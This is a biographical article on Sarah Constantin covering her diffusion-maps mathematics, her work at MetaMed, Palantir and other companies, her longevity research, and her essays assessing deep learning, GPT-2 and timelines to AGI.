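# Sarah Constantin: mathematician, technology researcher and writer on science and AI

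## Mathematics, MetaMed and the rationalist community, to 2015

Sarah Constantin is an American mathematician and writer who has worked in data science, machine learning, longevity research and science philanthropy. People who follow debates about AI mostly know her through her blog Otium and her newsletter Rough Diamonds. In 2023 she argued against expecting human-level AI soon, and in 2024 she withdrew part of that argument.

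Machine learning means building software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. AI doom is the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity, and "doomers" are people who hold it. Many doomers belong to the rationalist community, the writers and readers around the group blog LessWrong and related blogs, who care about sound reasoning and, from early on, have worried about risks from AI.

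### A doctorate in the geometry of data

Constantin's website lists a Princeton AB in 2010 and a Yale PhD in 2015, with a focus on applied harmonic analysis. Harmonic analysis studies functions by splitting them into simple waves, much as a chord can be split into notes, and the applied branch does this with signals and data. In *Rough Diamonds*, Constantin adds "old-school machine learning methods" to the description. According to *Sarah Constantin, Ph.D*, a biography on the longevity site lifespan.io, her doctoral work was on manifold learning, with applications to systems biology.

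Manifold learning deals with data that have far more measurements than real sources of variation. A biologist might record the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, which makes every cell a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. If most of the variation comes from one thing, such as how far each cell has matured, the points will lie near a winding curve in that space. A manifold is such a curve or surface, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the task is to recover it from the points alone. The standard older tool, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the straight directions along which the data spread out most. It is simple and fast, but it can fail when the shape bends. In those cases, according to *Landmark Diffusion Maps (L-dMaps)*, nonlinear methods are worth the extra computation.

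Mathematicians at Yale developed diffusion maps, one of the best known of these methods. Lafon (2004) described the method in *Diffusion Maps and Geometric Harmonics*, a thesis that Ronald Coifman directed, and Coifman and Lafon (2006) followed with the journal paper, *Diffusion maps*.

The method first computes a similarity for each pair of points x and y, such as k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/ε), which is close to 1 for near neighbours and almost 0 for distant pairs. The constant ε sets what counts as near. Dividing each similarity by the sum of x's similarities to all points gives a Markov matrix P, whose entries are the probabilities that a walker at x will move to y next. The walker nearly always moves to a close neighbour, so it can cross the data only by following their shape.

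The new coordinates come from the eigenvectors of P. An eigenvector is a list of values ψ, one for each point, that a step of the walk multiplies by a fixed factor λ, so that Pψ = λψ. The first has λ = 1 and the same value at every point, so it can't tell points apart. The next few shrink most slowly with each step and vary gradually along the data. After t steps, the point x has the coordinates (λ₁ᵗψ₁(x), λ₂ᵗψ₂(x), …), of which one keeps only the leading ones.

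In *Diffusion Maps*, Nadler, Lafon and colleagues explain distance in these coordinates in terms of probability. If one random walker starts at x and another at y, the diffusion distance between x and y measures how much the probability distributions of their positions differ after t steps. According to the encyclopedia entry *Diffusion map*, this equals the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points in these coordinates, provided that all the coordinates are kept.

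A five-point example shows how the method works. Removing one corner from a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 leaves five points in a horseshoe, labelled A to E in order. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the walker stays put half the time and otherwise moves to an adjacent corner, with equal chances where there are two.

| Point | Straight-line distance from A | Best single PCA coordinate | First diffusion coordinate |
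|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| C | 1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2.00 | −0.87 | −0.71 |
| E | 1.73 | −0.87 | −1.00 |

In a straight line, A is closer to E than to D, although E is at the far end of the curve. PCA gives A and B the same position, and does the same with D and E, while the first diffusion coordinate puts all five points in the right order. A walker at A stays there or moves to B with equal probability, so one step replaces A's value of 1 with the average of 1 and 0.71, or about 0.85. Every other value shrinks by the same factor. The factor for the second diffusion coordinate is 0.5. After four steps the two weights are about 0.53 and 0.06, so the first coordinate alone contains nearly all the information.

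It is less clear how much of this went into Constantin's own thesis. The American Mathematical Society's list of doctorates for 2014–15 gives its title as *Diffusion harmonics and dual geometry on Carnot manifolds*, but no adviser or abstract. Pansu (2016), in *Submanifolds and differential forms on Carnot manifolds*, defines a Carnot manifold as a smooth space with a set of preferred directions at each point, where combinations of movements in those directions (formally, iterated Lie brackets of vector fields) must generate every direction. For example, a small wheeled robot can turn and roll forward or back, but it cannot slide sideways. If it rolls forward, turns a little left, rolls back and turns right again, however, it ends up slightly to one side of where it began.

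The title therefore suggests a study of how diffusion behaves where movement is restricted in this way. The title and the phrase "manifold learning" suggest that the work is probably connected to the Yale method, diffusion maps, but neither the title nor the biographies name it.

### MetaMed

Constantin was working on medicine before she finished her doctorate. In *Personalized Medicine For Real*, she recalls being "part of the founding team" at MetaMed, a company that sold medical research to individual patients. MetaMed's *Our scientists, doctors & researchers* (2013) lists her among the researchers. Neither source gives her job title or starting date.

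Michael Vassar had been president of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), an organisation concerned with risks from AI. Pogorelc reported in *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians* that he formally started MetaMed in August 2012 with $500,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. His co-founders were Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who chaired the board; Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, who became chief executive; and Nevin Freeman. By the summer of 2013, when Pogorelc's article appeared, MetaMed had a little over twenty staff.

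A client first talked to a case manager, who gathered the medical records and helped decide which questions to ask. Researchers then searched the literature and checked it for problems such as funding bias and publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results). About two weeks later the client received a ten-page report to go through with a doctor. Sometimes the team suggested a further genetic or blood test, and Vassar told Pogorelc that for a very complex patient it might even design an experiment. Prices started at around $5,000. The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) put the rate at roughly $5,000 per 24 hours of research, noted that insurers did not usually pay, and advised healthy people to think carefully before buying.

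MetaMed was a rationalist project in its staff and pitch. The announcement on LessWrong, *MetaMed*, promised researchers who knew statistics and had in many cases read the site, and opened with the claim that 85% of doctors cannot solve simple Bayesian word problems. For example, suppose a disorder affects one pregnancy in 1,000, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy pregnancies. Among 1,000 women, about one will get a true positive and fifty will get a false one, so a positive result means a risk of about 2%, where many people would guess 90%. The founders bet that people who handled such evidence correctly could find treatments that ordinary doctors had missed. One of their inspirations was a woman who lost a fingertip, heard from her hospital that nothing could be done, and read the literature until she found a researcher whose experimental therapy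 grew it back.

Vassar's hopes went well beyond medicine. A hostile article reproduced on EncycloReader quotes him on a "fairly total cultural transition" between about 2020 and 2035, which he said his own people should lead.

Some LessWrong readers doubted the product from the start. The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who had done statistical work for hospitals and insurers. This commenter pointed out that more than 90% of American academic hospitals already subscribed to UpToDate, a reference service in which specialists summarise the research on each disease and grade the treatments. MetaMed's sample report on gout looked much the same, the commenter said, and its researchers were often medical students or doctoral students from other fields. A better literature search also would not have prevented the mistakes the commenter had seen in hospital records, such as a pharmacy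 delivering a drug late, or a patient who was not moved after a transfer order and stayed on a floor where no one was responsible for them. Defenders replied that UpToDate had little reason to cover rare conditions in depth, and that findings take many years to reach ordinary practice. The commenter doubted that a day's work by students would shorten that delay.

### Why the company closed

MetaMed went out of business in 2015, and the people who ran it have given different reasons. Mowshowitz blames a lack of demand. The company had assumed that people who believed it could find life-saving information would pay a small fraction of what that information was worth to them. He recalls that well over a hundred potential clients said they believed it could, but most bought nothing, and most of those who did buy haggled for the smallest possible project. After more than forty cases, the team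 concluded that clients were judging reports by whether they looked expensive. One dissatisfied client showed the team an example of the kind of report they should have produced, a colourful, well-designed packet that was completely out of date. Mowshowitz draws on the economist Robin Hanson's thesis that health care serves largely to show that people care and are acting responsibly, so a patient who departs from the doctor's advice takes the blame for whatever follows.

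Tallinn's explanation was that MetaMed had handled too few cases to learn from them and improve. That is compatible with weak demand. It would also be hard for anyone to learn which methods worked from forty-odd cases spread over many different illnesses.

The weak point in Mowshowitz's theory is that it assumes the reports were valuable. He believes MetaMed had the information its clients needed, though he admits he is biased. If the commenter with the hospital experience was right and the reports added little to what a specialist could already look up, no theory about signalling is needed to explain why people were reluctant to pay $5,000. Another reader asked whether the company followed up with patients to see if its recommendations had brought relief. Such data could decide between the two explanations, but neither Mowshowitz nor Constantin offers any.

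Constantin's account partly supports both sides. She thinks the team was "pretty successful" at spotting places where standard treatment lagged behind the evidence. Her example is the mirror box, which relieves pain in a missing limb by creating the illusion that the limb is still there. Randomised trials have confirmed the effect, but the mirror box never became standard care. MetaMed had also set out to rescue patients from their doctors' mistakes, but she reports never seeing a clear case of an obviously wrong treatment, except where money trouble had forced a patient into substandard care. She also came to believe that tailoring treatment of common diseases to a patient's genes has very little use, because in most cases nobody knows enough about how genes affect the response.

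Constantin thinks MetaMed's main problem was a lack of focus. It was attempting half a dozen things under the name of personalised medicine, including lifestyle advice for healthy people, which she says she nearly always thought was a bad idea. She would have kept the research for patients with rare, incurable diseases. These patients and their families are highly motivated, genetic data make a real difference to them, and a drug that works for one can help others. Most of the stories that had inspired the founders were of this type. The physicist Leo Szilard designed the radiation treatment that cured his own bladder cancer, and the computer scientist Matt Might analysed his son's genome to find the cause of a rare disorder. To do the same for paying clients, MetaMed would have needed far more expertise in biology and its own experimental programme, which it never got going. Constantin partly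 blames herself. She was too reluctant to approach prominent biologists and doctors because she was embarrassed at being a layman, and she learned only later that experts work with laymen all the time.

Some LessWrong readers had wanted to treat the company as a test of their community's way of thinking. One commenter argued in advance that it would be a poor test because over 95% of startups fail. Even if rationalist methods doubled the chance of success from 5% to 10%, the chance of failure would drop only from 95% to 90%, so failure should hardly change anyone's mind.

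The part of MetaMed's failure most relevant to Constantin's later writing was its attempt to automate diagnosis. The company hoped to build a program that would combine a patient's symptoms, genetic data and laboratory results with published research and rank the likely diagnoses and treatments. Constantin had been "a big believer" in the idea until she tried to build it and met obstacles that she calls "fundamentally philosophical". The answers depended on how someone had framed the problem, and she saw no way to avoid this. Expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists have put into a usable form, therefore needed an impractical and expensive amount of human labour before they could start. She was describing technology from before large language models, which can take in case notes and research papers as plain text.

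## Machine-learning jobs and longevity research, 2015 to 2023

Constantin worked at Palantir Technologies in 2016 and 2017, on the commercial side of a company that sells data software to businesses and governments. MetaMed's diagnosis program had failed because it needed too much human labour, but Palantir had built a business on that kind of labour. Constantin calls her job there data science, while the Pirate Wires editors' introduction to Constantin (2025) gives her title as "deployed computational engineer".

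Her other three machine-learning jobs have no published dates. Constantin lists Palantir, Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Starsky Robotics, in that order, in a short biography. Nanotronics appears only in a later list.

### Palantir and the work of collecting data

In her 2024 essay *The Great Data Integration Schlep* (a schlep is a tedious chore), Constantin wrote about what she had learned. Before a company can use machine learning, or even ordinary statistics, someone has to gather its data in one place and put them into tables. Many manufacturers have never done this. Some of their records are on paper, and each machine on the factory floor may store its sensor readings where the team at the next machine can't see them. Constantin had heard of a major aerospace manufacturer that kept its aircraft quality tests as scans of handwritten forms, which made it almost impossible to look for trends.

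People who have data often don't want to share it. Constantin says a software vendor may find it easier to close a multimillion-dollar sale than to get access to the data it needs to deliver the product. Chip makers fear industrial espionage, and drug companies keep trade secrets even from their own departments. One company she worked with expected prospective vendors to spend over $1 million of their own money on a secure room before it agreed to buy anything. Employees may also stall because they think the new tool will replace them or make their work look bad.

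Palantir's answer was to send staff to customers' sites, at least a third of them by Constantin's estimate, to set up the software, teach employees to use it and negotiate for data. They also had to find out what was going wrong in the organisation, which people there might not want to admit. At the customer where Constantin worked, about ten data scientists worked on a single risk score for another department, whose head did not believe in probabilities between zero and one and threw the score away. Constantin says she was not exceptionally good at finding such problems, because she asked blunt questions and then backed off when people reacted badly.

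Once the data arrive, someone has to clean them. If two columns in a table are identical, they may be copies of one sensor's output, and an engineer can delete one. They may also come from two sensors that agreed only because a setting was switched off during that run. The engineer can't tell which from the table alone and has to ask someone who knows the machine. Both the negotiating and the cleaning grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Constantin concludes that AI, like office computers before it, will change large companies only as fast as people can adapt.

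Readers on LessWrong were divided. One had worked at a hedge fund where staff spent a lot of time cleaning financial data, even though the fund bought it in standardised form from specialist vendors. Another, from a large technology firm, replied that big companies already knew the value of their data and that AI would speed up the cleaning by orders of magnitude, so the obstacle would last a few years at most. A third pointed out that a company could give an AI agent the same access as an employee. That would help less than it seems, because in Constantin's account employees can't access one another's data.

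Her complaint that ChatGPT and Claude took longer to reformat a file than she did with a script is the most dated part of the essay. The problem of the two sensors has dated less, because even a much better model would have to get the answer from outside the file.

### Recursion, Starsky and Nanotronics

Recursion, in Salt Lake City, was looking for treatments for rare genetic diseases. MIT Technology Review's *Machine Vision Helps Spot New Drug Treatments* (2017) describes it as a forty-person startup that used robots and image software to find new uses for existing drugs. In The Enterprisers Project's *A bold machine learning project*, Recursion's chief technology officer, Blake Borgeson, explained the company's goal of treating 100 diseases within ten years. Recursion (2017) expected its experiments to produce tens of millions of microscope images.

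Constantin worked on phenotypic screens, a way of finding drugs by their visible effects. In a typical screen, researchers disable a gene in healthy cells to imitate a disease, photograph the cells, and train software to recognise how they differ from normal ones. They then test drugs on the sick cells to see whether any makes them look healthy again. They don't need to know beforehand which molecule the drug should act on. Constantin thought the approach was very useful at the start of drug development because it let researchers search through more candidates.

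At Starsky she worked on video analysis for self-driving trucks. According to The Hustle's *The road to autonomous trucking is paved with more diesel mechanics*, the company started in 2016 with plans to replace human-driven trucks, but came to run three autonomous trucks alongside 36 regular ones. It shut down in March 2020. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, mostly blamed supervised machine learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled, such as video frames with every vehicle outlined. He said it was sophisticated pattern-matching and did not live up to the hype. Towards Data Science's *Machine learning works* quotes this verdict and disagrees with the wider conclusion that machine learning is all hype, though its author had a stake in the question, having contributed to software for running such models. Constantin has published far less about Starsky than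 about Palantir, and describes it in a single phrase in her job list.

Nanotronics, in New York, uses imaging, automation and AI to find flaws in manufactured goods. In 2022 it reported that customers in fifteen countries were using its systems, in industries from aerospace to health care. It was also selling AIPC, a product for controlling factory processes. In Constantin's words, the company built "AI-controlled factories for every manufacturing industry". In her profile at the Roots of Progress Institute, which supports writing about technological progress, the only industry she mentions is semiconductor manufacturing.

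Factories that use data usually rely on statistical process control, which is nearly a hundred years old. Engineers follow a few measurements, such as a temperature or the thickness of a coating, and step in when one moves outside its normal range. Constantin points out that modern machines record much more data, most of which factories ignore or delete. A learning system could in principle use all the readings together and catch a fault that shows up only as an unusual combination of individually normal values. But it would first need a combined dataset, which in her experience most factories do not have. Matthew Putman, the chief executive of Nanotronics, predicted in *AI will have profound implications on manufacturing* a bigger transformation than the arrival of automation. Constantin also expects large gains, but thinks they will come slowly.

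### The Longevity Research Institute

By early 2018 Constantin had left Recursion and was preparing her own organisation, due to launch in April. On 8 May she announced in *Introducing the Longevity Research Institute* (Constantin, 2018) that she had founded it as a nonprofit. The initials LRI are now also used by the Lifespan Research Institute, formed in October 2024 when the Lifespan Extension Advocacy Foundation merged with the SENS Research Foundation. The two institutes are easy to confuse because the Lifespan Extension Advocacy Foundation ran lifespan.io, which had interviewed Constantin about her institute.

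In her announcement, Constantin wrote that researchers had reported longer healthy life in mammals from more than fifty compounds, but that few outside laboratories had repeated the experiments and many of the original studies had poor methods. She blamed incentives. A lifespan study in mice takes two to four years, too slow for academics who need to publish. Drug companies had little reason to pay for one because the US Food and Drug Administration does not count ageing as a disease and a company can get a drug approved without such a study. The institute would therefore fund academics and hire contract laboratories to do the tests. Its deadline for identifying therapies that demonstrably extend healthy human life was 2030, according to Hill's 2018 lifespan.io interview, *Sarah Constantin*.

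Hill asked why anyone should wait for mice to die when biomarkers, such as blood tests and chemical marks on DNA, can already predict mortality. Constantin agreed that they predicted it well, with an AUC of 0.8 to 0.9. The AUC is the chance that a test assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who dies than to one who survives, and guessing would score 0.5. But a treatment can improve a biomarker without lengthening life. Her example was calorie restriction in primates, which clearly improves markers of ageing although its effect on lifespan remains uncertain. She planned to measure biomarkers for early results and also to follow the animals for their whole lives.

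The studies were to be blind and randomised, to keep chance differences between the groups and the hopes of the staff from shaping the result. They would use genetically mixed mice, because a drug that helps one inbred strain may be correcting a weakness specific to it. The institute also promised to register its designs in advance and publish all its data. Constantin said her work in data science had made her very aware of how easily people fool themselves, since anyone who tests enough hypotheses and picks the right subgroups can find a spurious effect.

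### The pineal gland study

The first two candidates were C3 carboxyfullerene, a modified buckyball (a football-shaped carbon molecule), and a substance from the pineal gland, which makes the sleep hormone melatonin. Constantin had looked into the second a year earlier. The top entry in a database of life-extending drugs was epithalamin, a pineal gland extract reported to extend lifespan by 31% in mice. In *Do Pineal Gland Extracts Promote Longevity*, Constantin (2017) reviewed the studies behind such claims, which were largely by Vladimir Anisimov and Vladimir Khavinson in Russia.

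Anisimov had reported that daily epithalamin lengthened the lives of female rats by 10% or 25%, depending on the dose, and of female mice of one strain by 40%. It did not significantly help rats that were already old. The abstract of *Pineal peptide preparation epithalamin increases the lifespan of fruit flies* gives lifespan gains of 11 to 31% across flies, mice and rats, but the mortality rate did not change in one of the two mouse strains.

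Khavinson's most striking result came from 94 elderly women at a home for war veterans in St Petersburg. Over six years, 81.8% of the untreated women died, compared with 45.8% of those who had received epithalamin for two years. The trial had four groups of about two dozen women each, so the gap comes to eight or nine deaths. Constantin thought the study was small for measuring mortality but that "something might be going on here". She wrote that if the animal results held up, the effect would be the largest she had seen from anything except a highly restrictive diet or an obviously dangerous drug dose. Few people had studied the substance and the possible gain was large, so a test seemed well worth its cost.

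In a list of past jobs, she summarizes the outcome as "ground-up pineal glands don't make mice live longer" and describes the nonprofit as defunct. She does not give a dose, the number of mice or their survival times, and she reports no result for carboxyfullerene.

It is unclear which substance the mice received. Constantin named epithalamin in the interview but epitalon in her founding announcement. *Epitalon and Epithalamin*, a 2026 review, describes epithalamin as a mixture of many substances from the pineal gland and epitalon as a single synthetic molecule made of four amino acids. Evidence about one does not apply directly to the other. "Ground-up pineal glands" sounds like epithalamin, though it could also be a joke about either substance.

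A null result is still valuable in a field like this one. If laboratories test 200 useless compounds and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about ten will pass, and about five of those will seem to lengthen life. If journals print only those five, readers will see five promising drugs and no failures. Each has about a 2.5% chance of passing in the same direction again, so repeating each test once, independently, would expose nearly all of them if someone published the results.

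A null result from a larger study can rule out smaller effects. Suppose untreated mice live 900 days on average, with a standard deviation of 200 days, and the study has fifty mice in each group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then 200 × √(2/50), or 40 days. If the two averages were equal, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 78 days lost to 78 days gained, or roughly 9% of the average lifespan either way. That result would be strong evidence against a true gain of 31%, but the study could easily miss a gain of 5%. Without Constantin's numbers, it is impossible to tell which effects her study excluded.

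The age at which treatment starts also matters. The Interventions Testing Program, a US government-funded effort, tests compounds in large numbers of genetically mixed mice. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Interventions Testing Program Shows that Another Eleven Compounds Do Not Slow* (2026), α-ketoglutarate had looked promising in earlier studies with lifelong dosing, but the program found no benefit when treatment started at 7 or 18 months. Anisimov had found no significant effect in old rats, so a failure in mice treated from youth would contradict his main claim, but a failure in old mice would not.

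Constantin's result has had little visible effect on what others write about the substance. ScienceBlog's *Review of Anti Aging Drugs* (2025) found one study each for epithalamin and epitalon in the DrugAge database, both from Anisimov's group. Cognitive Vitality's *Epithalamin and Epithalon* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the Russian trials in people. A full report with survival curves would have given these reviewers something to cite.

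### Daphnia Labs

After about a year at the institute, Constantin wanted to look for new drugs as well as check old ones. In *Sarah Constantin on the Daphnia of Daphnia Labs*, an interview from around the end of 2019, she says she first planned to use *C. elegans*, a tiny worm often used in ageing research. Leon Peshkin, a systems biologist at Harvard Medical School, persuaded her to use *Daphnia*, or water fleas, instead. The worms live in dirt and clear toxins very well, so a drug may fail in them only because it never builds up. Water fleas are sensitive to chemicals, live for about a month and are transparent, which makes them easy to film.

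Advisers told Constantin that new compounds could produce valuable patents and that the project made more sense as a business. She set up Daphnia Labs as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. This may be why Pirate Wires says that she founded "a company" to research life extension, although the Longevity Research Institute was a nonprofit.

The plan was to keep water fleas in many tanks, each with a different compound, and to film them throughout their lives. Software would track each animal's movements and learn which patterns went with age or approaching death. A compound would count as a hit if the animals lived longer, stayed active longer or kept moving like young ones. In a comparable screen on worms, 5% of drugs with known effects in mammals had lengthened the worms' lives, and Constantin expected to do at least as well. The company would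 start with thousands of compounds and go on to test ten to twenty in mice. She calculated that this could halve the cost of research before human trials, if results in water fleas predicted well enough what would work in mammals.

That was a large assumption. Water fleas share about 60% of their genes with humans, roughly as many as fruit flies do, and they usually die of intestinal failure. The Longevity Research Institute had been founded on scepticism about this kind of analogy between invertebrates and people. The two positions are compatible as long as water fleas are used only to choose candidates, which are then judged by their results in mice. The savings, however, depend on the water flea tests picking good candidates.

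By the time of the interview, the company had a prototype and its first data. It was testing whether rapamycin and metformin, which lengthen life in many other animals, did the same in water fleas, and it hoped to raise its first round of investment in 2020. That September, Constantin gave a talk on the ageing immune system at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. She does not say in her later profiles whether Daphnia Labs found investors or when it stopped work, and she leaves it out of the job list on Rough Diamonds. Academic researchers have since described a similar system that raises water fleas in large numbers, tracks their traits, and uses machine learning on those traits to judge whether a treatment slows ageing.

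## The blogs and the case against expecting AGI soon, to 2023

Constantin has kept three blogs alongside these jobs, though their exact start dates are unclear. Otium, on WordPress, was running by January 2017. The second, srconstantin.github.io, includes copies of older Otium posts, but its About page mentions Daphnia Labs and so dates from around 2019 at the earliest. Rough Diamonds, the Substack newsletter, was running by April 2023.

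On the second blog, Constantin names two recurring themes, "deep dives into the scientific literature" and "reflections on how to think well". Her review of the pineal gland studies fits the first, and a post surveying psychological research on rational thinking fits both. In that post she discussed what the psychologist Keith Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to block out context and experience and just follow formal rules. For example, someone judging only whether "penguins can fly" follows from "all birds can fly" and "penguins are birds" must answer yes, despite knowing that penguins can't fly. Constantin speculated that there might be a "cognitive decoupling elite" who are unusually good at this.

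The phrase "cognitive decoupling" spread more widely than the research behind it. Fellow blogger Drossbucket built more speculation on it in *The cognitive decoupling elite*, and John Nerst then wrote a clearer summary and attached it to a noisy online controversy. In *Cognitive decoupling*, Drossbucket admits to having taken the term from Constantin's post because it sounded good, without doing the reading.

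AI has always been one of several subjects Constantin writes about. Of the twelve posts she published on Rough Diamonds between 9 April and 16 July 2024, two have AI or language models in the title. Others deal with gene editing, nerve cells and a machine that detects fentanyl.

### Measuring deep learning

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units and adjust the strengths of the connections during training. In *Performance Trends in AI* (January 2017), Constantin examined how much deep learning had improved performance. She collected scores from before and after its arrival and looked for jumps above the existing trend.

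| Field | What the scores showed | Jump with deep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Giraffe, a deep-learning engine from 2015, played at about the level of late-1990s engines | No |
| Go | AlphaGo was far ahead of earlier programs but used much more hardware and data | Not clearly |
| Images | Accuracy in the ImageNet competition rose sharply in 2012 | Yes |
| Speech | Errors dropped in 2011; by 2016 Microsoft got 6.3% of words wrong in phone conversations | Yes |
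| Translation | Human judges much preferred Google's new neural system, but standard scores had barely moved since 2012 | Unclear |
| Other language tasks | The best programs for analogies and paraphrases did not use deep learning | No |

She concluded that in games "you get out what you put in". Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score ten times the opponent's. AlphaGo's rating rose at best linearly while its hardware grew exponentially, so a better rating on the same hardware would need better algorithms.

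Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, but later added a correction at the top of the post. Suppose a program's accuracy goes from 80% to 90% and then to 95%. The second gain looks half as big as the first, but the error rate halves both times. By this measure, progress on ImageNet was roughly steady from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump in 2012. Progress on handwritten digits still slowed. The error rate nearly halved within five years of 1998, to 0.4%, and took around fifteen more to halve again.

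She also watched videos of trained programs playing Atari games. In Breakout, where a bat bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the program had discovered the best strategy, tunneling through the wall to hit the bricks from behind. Yet its bat moved in jerks and did not wait where the ball was going to land, so it evidently had not learned the law of reflection. Constantin called this creative learning without conceptual learning. She tentatively attributed the whole pattern to deep learning being better suited to sights and sounds than to symbols. She found no evidence that the algorithms of the time would soon lead to general AI.

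The post was mostly right about 2016, but the pattern it described did not last. In December 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines. Constantin had seen no special benefit from deep learning in language, which later became its most visible success. She had also agreed with the researcher Miles Brundage that systems able to apply what they learned on one task to another had not yet had their breakthrough. That breakthrough came with LLMs, and no one could have predicted it from the performance curves of 2016.

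### Concepts and percepts

The performance data could not settle whether deep learning might become general in principle. A month later, Constantin (2017) turned to theory in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*. She argued that if human-level AI arrived within about a hundred years, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough, because enlarging and adjusting existing systems would not be enough.

Her argument starts from sentences such as "All men are mortal". People can reason with "all" and "there exists", and she thought a general intelligence must be able to do so too. Machine learning works with probabilities, and giving this sentence a probability requires defining what counts as a man. If the raw data are images of 64 × 64 pixels, "men" has to be some collection of such images. If a new camera then takes images of 128 × 128 pixels, none of them belongs to that collection. Constantin calls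 a cluster of similar data points a percept, and uses "concept" for something that stays the same when the form of the data changes. She did not think anyone knew how to express concepts in the language of machine learning.

Constantin thought neural networks would not help, because she regarded them as simplified versions of more general probability models. If nobody could solve the problem with the general models, she reasoned, nobody knew how to solve it with the simplified ones. She qualified this after a reader pointed out that some calculations provably work in simple networks but not in general ones.

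Constantin recognised that a network might learn concepts by itself even if nobody knew how to build them, but she was sceptical that training would achieve this. She thought image recognition worked well because researchers already understood a good deal about vision and had built that knowledge into their networks. She also drew on biology, where larger drug screens had not reliably produced more successful drugs. She thought getting AI by accident from very big networks was as unlikely as getting a cancer cure by accident from huge amounts of molecular data.

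A reader on LessWrong asked what a network would have to do to change Constantin's mind, and offered some candidates. One network generated pictures of faces from lists of numbers. Researchers could average the lists for faces with glasses to get a direction for "glasses", then use it to add a pair to another face without altering the rest. Another network had learned only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, yet one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. A second reader was unimpressed because the mood of a review is obviously useful for predicting its wording. But that is also a reason to expect more such discoveries, since representing objects and causes may also help a network predict text.

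Constantin had classed neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method of training them, as major breakthroughs, and new network designs as minor ones. She thought that reaching human-level AI without even a minor breakthrough was very unlikely. Four months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's LLMs. It would count as minor on her scale, and much of the progress that followed came from making transformers larger and training them on more data. So far, this progress is stronger evidence against her main claim, about the need for a major breakthrough, than against her weaker claim about the need for at least a minor one.

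### GPT-2 and the inattentive reader

In *Distinctions in Types of Thought*, Constantin (October 2017) tried to identify the mental functions that machine learning was not touching. One distinction she considered was between effortless perception and effortful attention. After OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model that could continue any text in a matching style, in February 2019, she used this distinction to explain what was disturbing about the model.

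In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) asked what GPT-2's samples revealed about the people reading them. The samples looked completely normal when she skimmed them, but she noticed inconsistencies when she read carefully. A news story about unicorns said they had one distinctive horn and, a sentence later, four. In a battle scene, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong even when she asked them to look.

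She concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". The test requires a machine to pass for a person in written conversation. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that much human talk only strings together words that usually go together. This fitted Constantin's experience of interviewing job applicants, who all seemed bright, though most could not solve a simple maths problem. She therefore thought that effortless pattern recognition was within reach of machine learning, but that explicit reasoning was generally beyond it. She advised readers to stop assuming that a passage they could not follow must be true, and to treat it as if they had never read it.

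The newsletter Last Week in AI republished the post that September with a note that it applied equally to the larger versions of GPT-2. It does not apply to current models, which keep track of details such as how many horns a unicorn has and reason through problems in steps. The advice about skimming has held up better, though a reader who concentrates can no longer count on recognizing machine-written text by its contradictions.

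### "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer"

By April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, many people in the rationalist community thought that AGI might be close and that it would probably kill everyone. Constantin explained why she disagreed in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*. She accepted much of their case, including that a capable AI with goals of its own would be dangerous and that aligning it (giving it goals compatible with human survival) would be very hard. But she disagreed about how soon anyone could build one. The LessWrong post sharing the essay, *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, gives her expected timeline as more than ten years.

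The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI that doomers fear must have agency, meaning that it can pursue goals in the real world coherently and persistently.
2. Agency requires a world model, an ability to reason about cause and effect, and goals that survive a change in the concepts used to describe the world.
3. Existing systems lack all of these, and the research that most of the field was doing would not supply them soon.
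4. So an AI of the dangerous kind is probably more than ten years away.

This argument is stronger than it may look. If agency really needs all the ingredients, Constantin is right as long as any one of them stays missing. But the ingredients may not be independent. If training on ever more data produces one, it may well produce the others.

A world model is an internal representation of how the world works that a mind can use to predict the results of its actions. Constantin contrasted this with knowing which words go together. A LessWrong reader accepted that AGI would need a world model but doubted that anyone could tell when an AI had acquired one, because researchers understood so little of what happens inside these systems. If so, it is risky to be confident that existing systems lack one. The reader compared this to walking towards a cliff in the dark, where it is sensible to test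 the ground at every step.

**Cause and effect.** An agent has to predict what each possible action would do, and records of past events are often not enough for that. In a video game, for example, a switch might turn on a lamp and also open a door. Recordings would show the lamp on whenever the door is open, so the lamp might be what opens the door. A player can rule this out by smashing the lamp, pressing the switch and seeing the door open anyway. Constantin expected little investment in robots that could learn by experimenting in the physical world. She thought that training in simulation had a poor record, that training in the real world was expensive, and that a robot that learned would cost more than a conventional industrial one.

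One reader agreed about robots but asked why video games would not be enough. The reader argued that developers had already trained AIs on multiplayer games, where every move is an experiment, and that the data would only get cheaper. This objection seems partly right, since an AI can learn to experiment by playing games, but it can't learn from them how a real drug or machine will behave.

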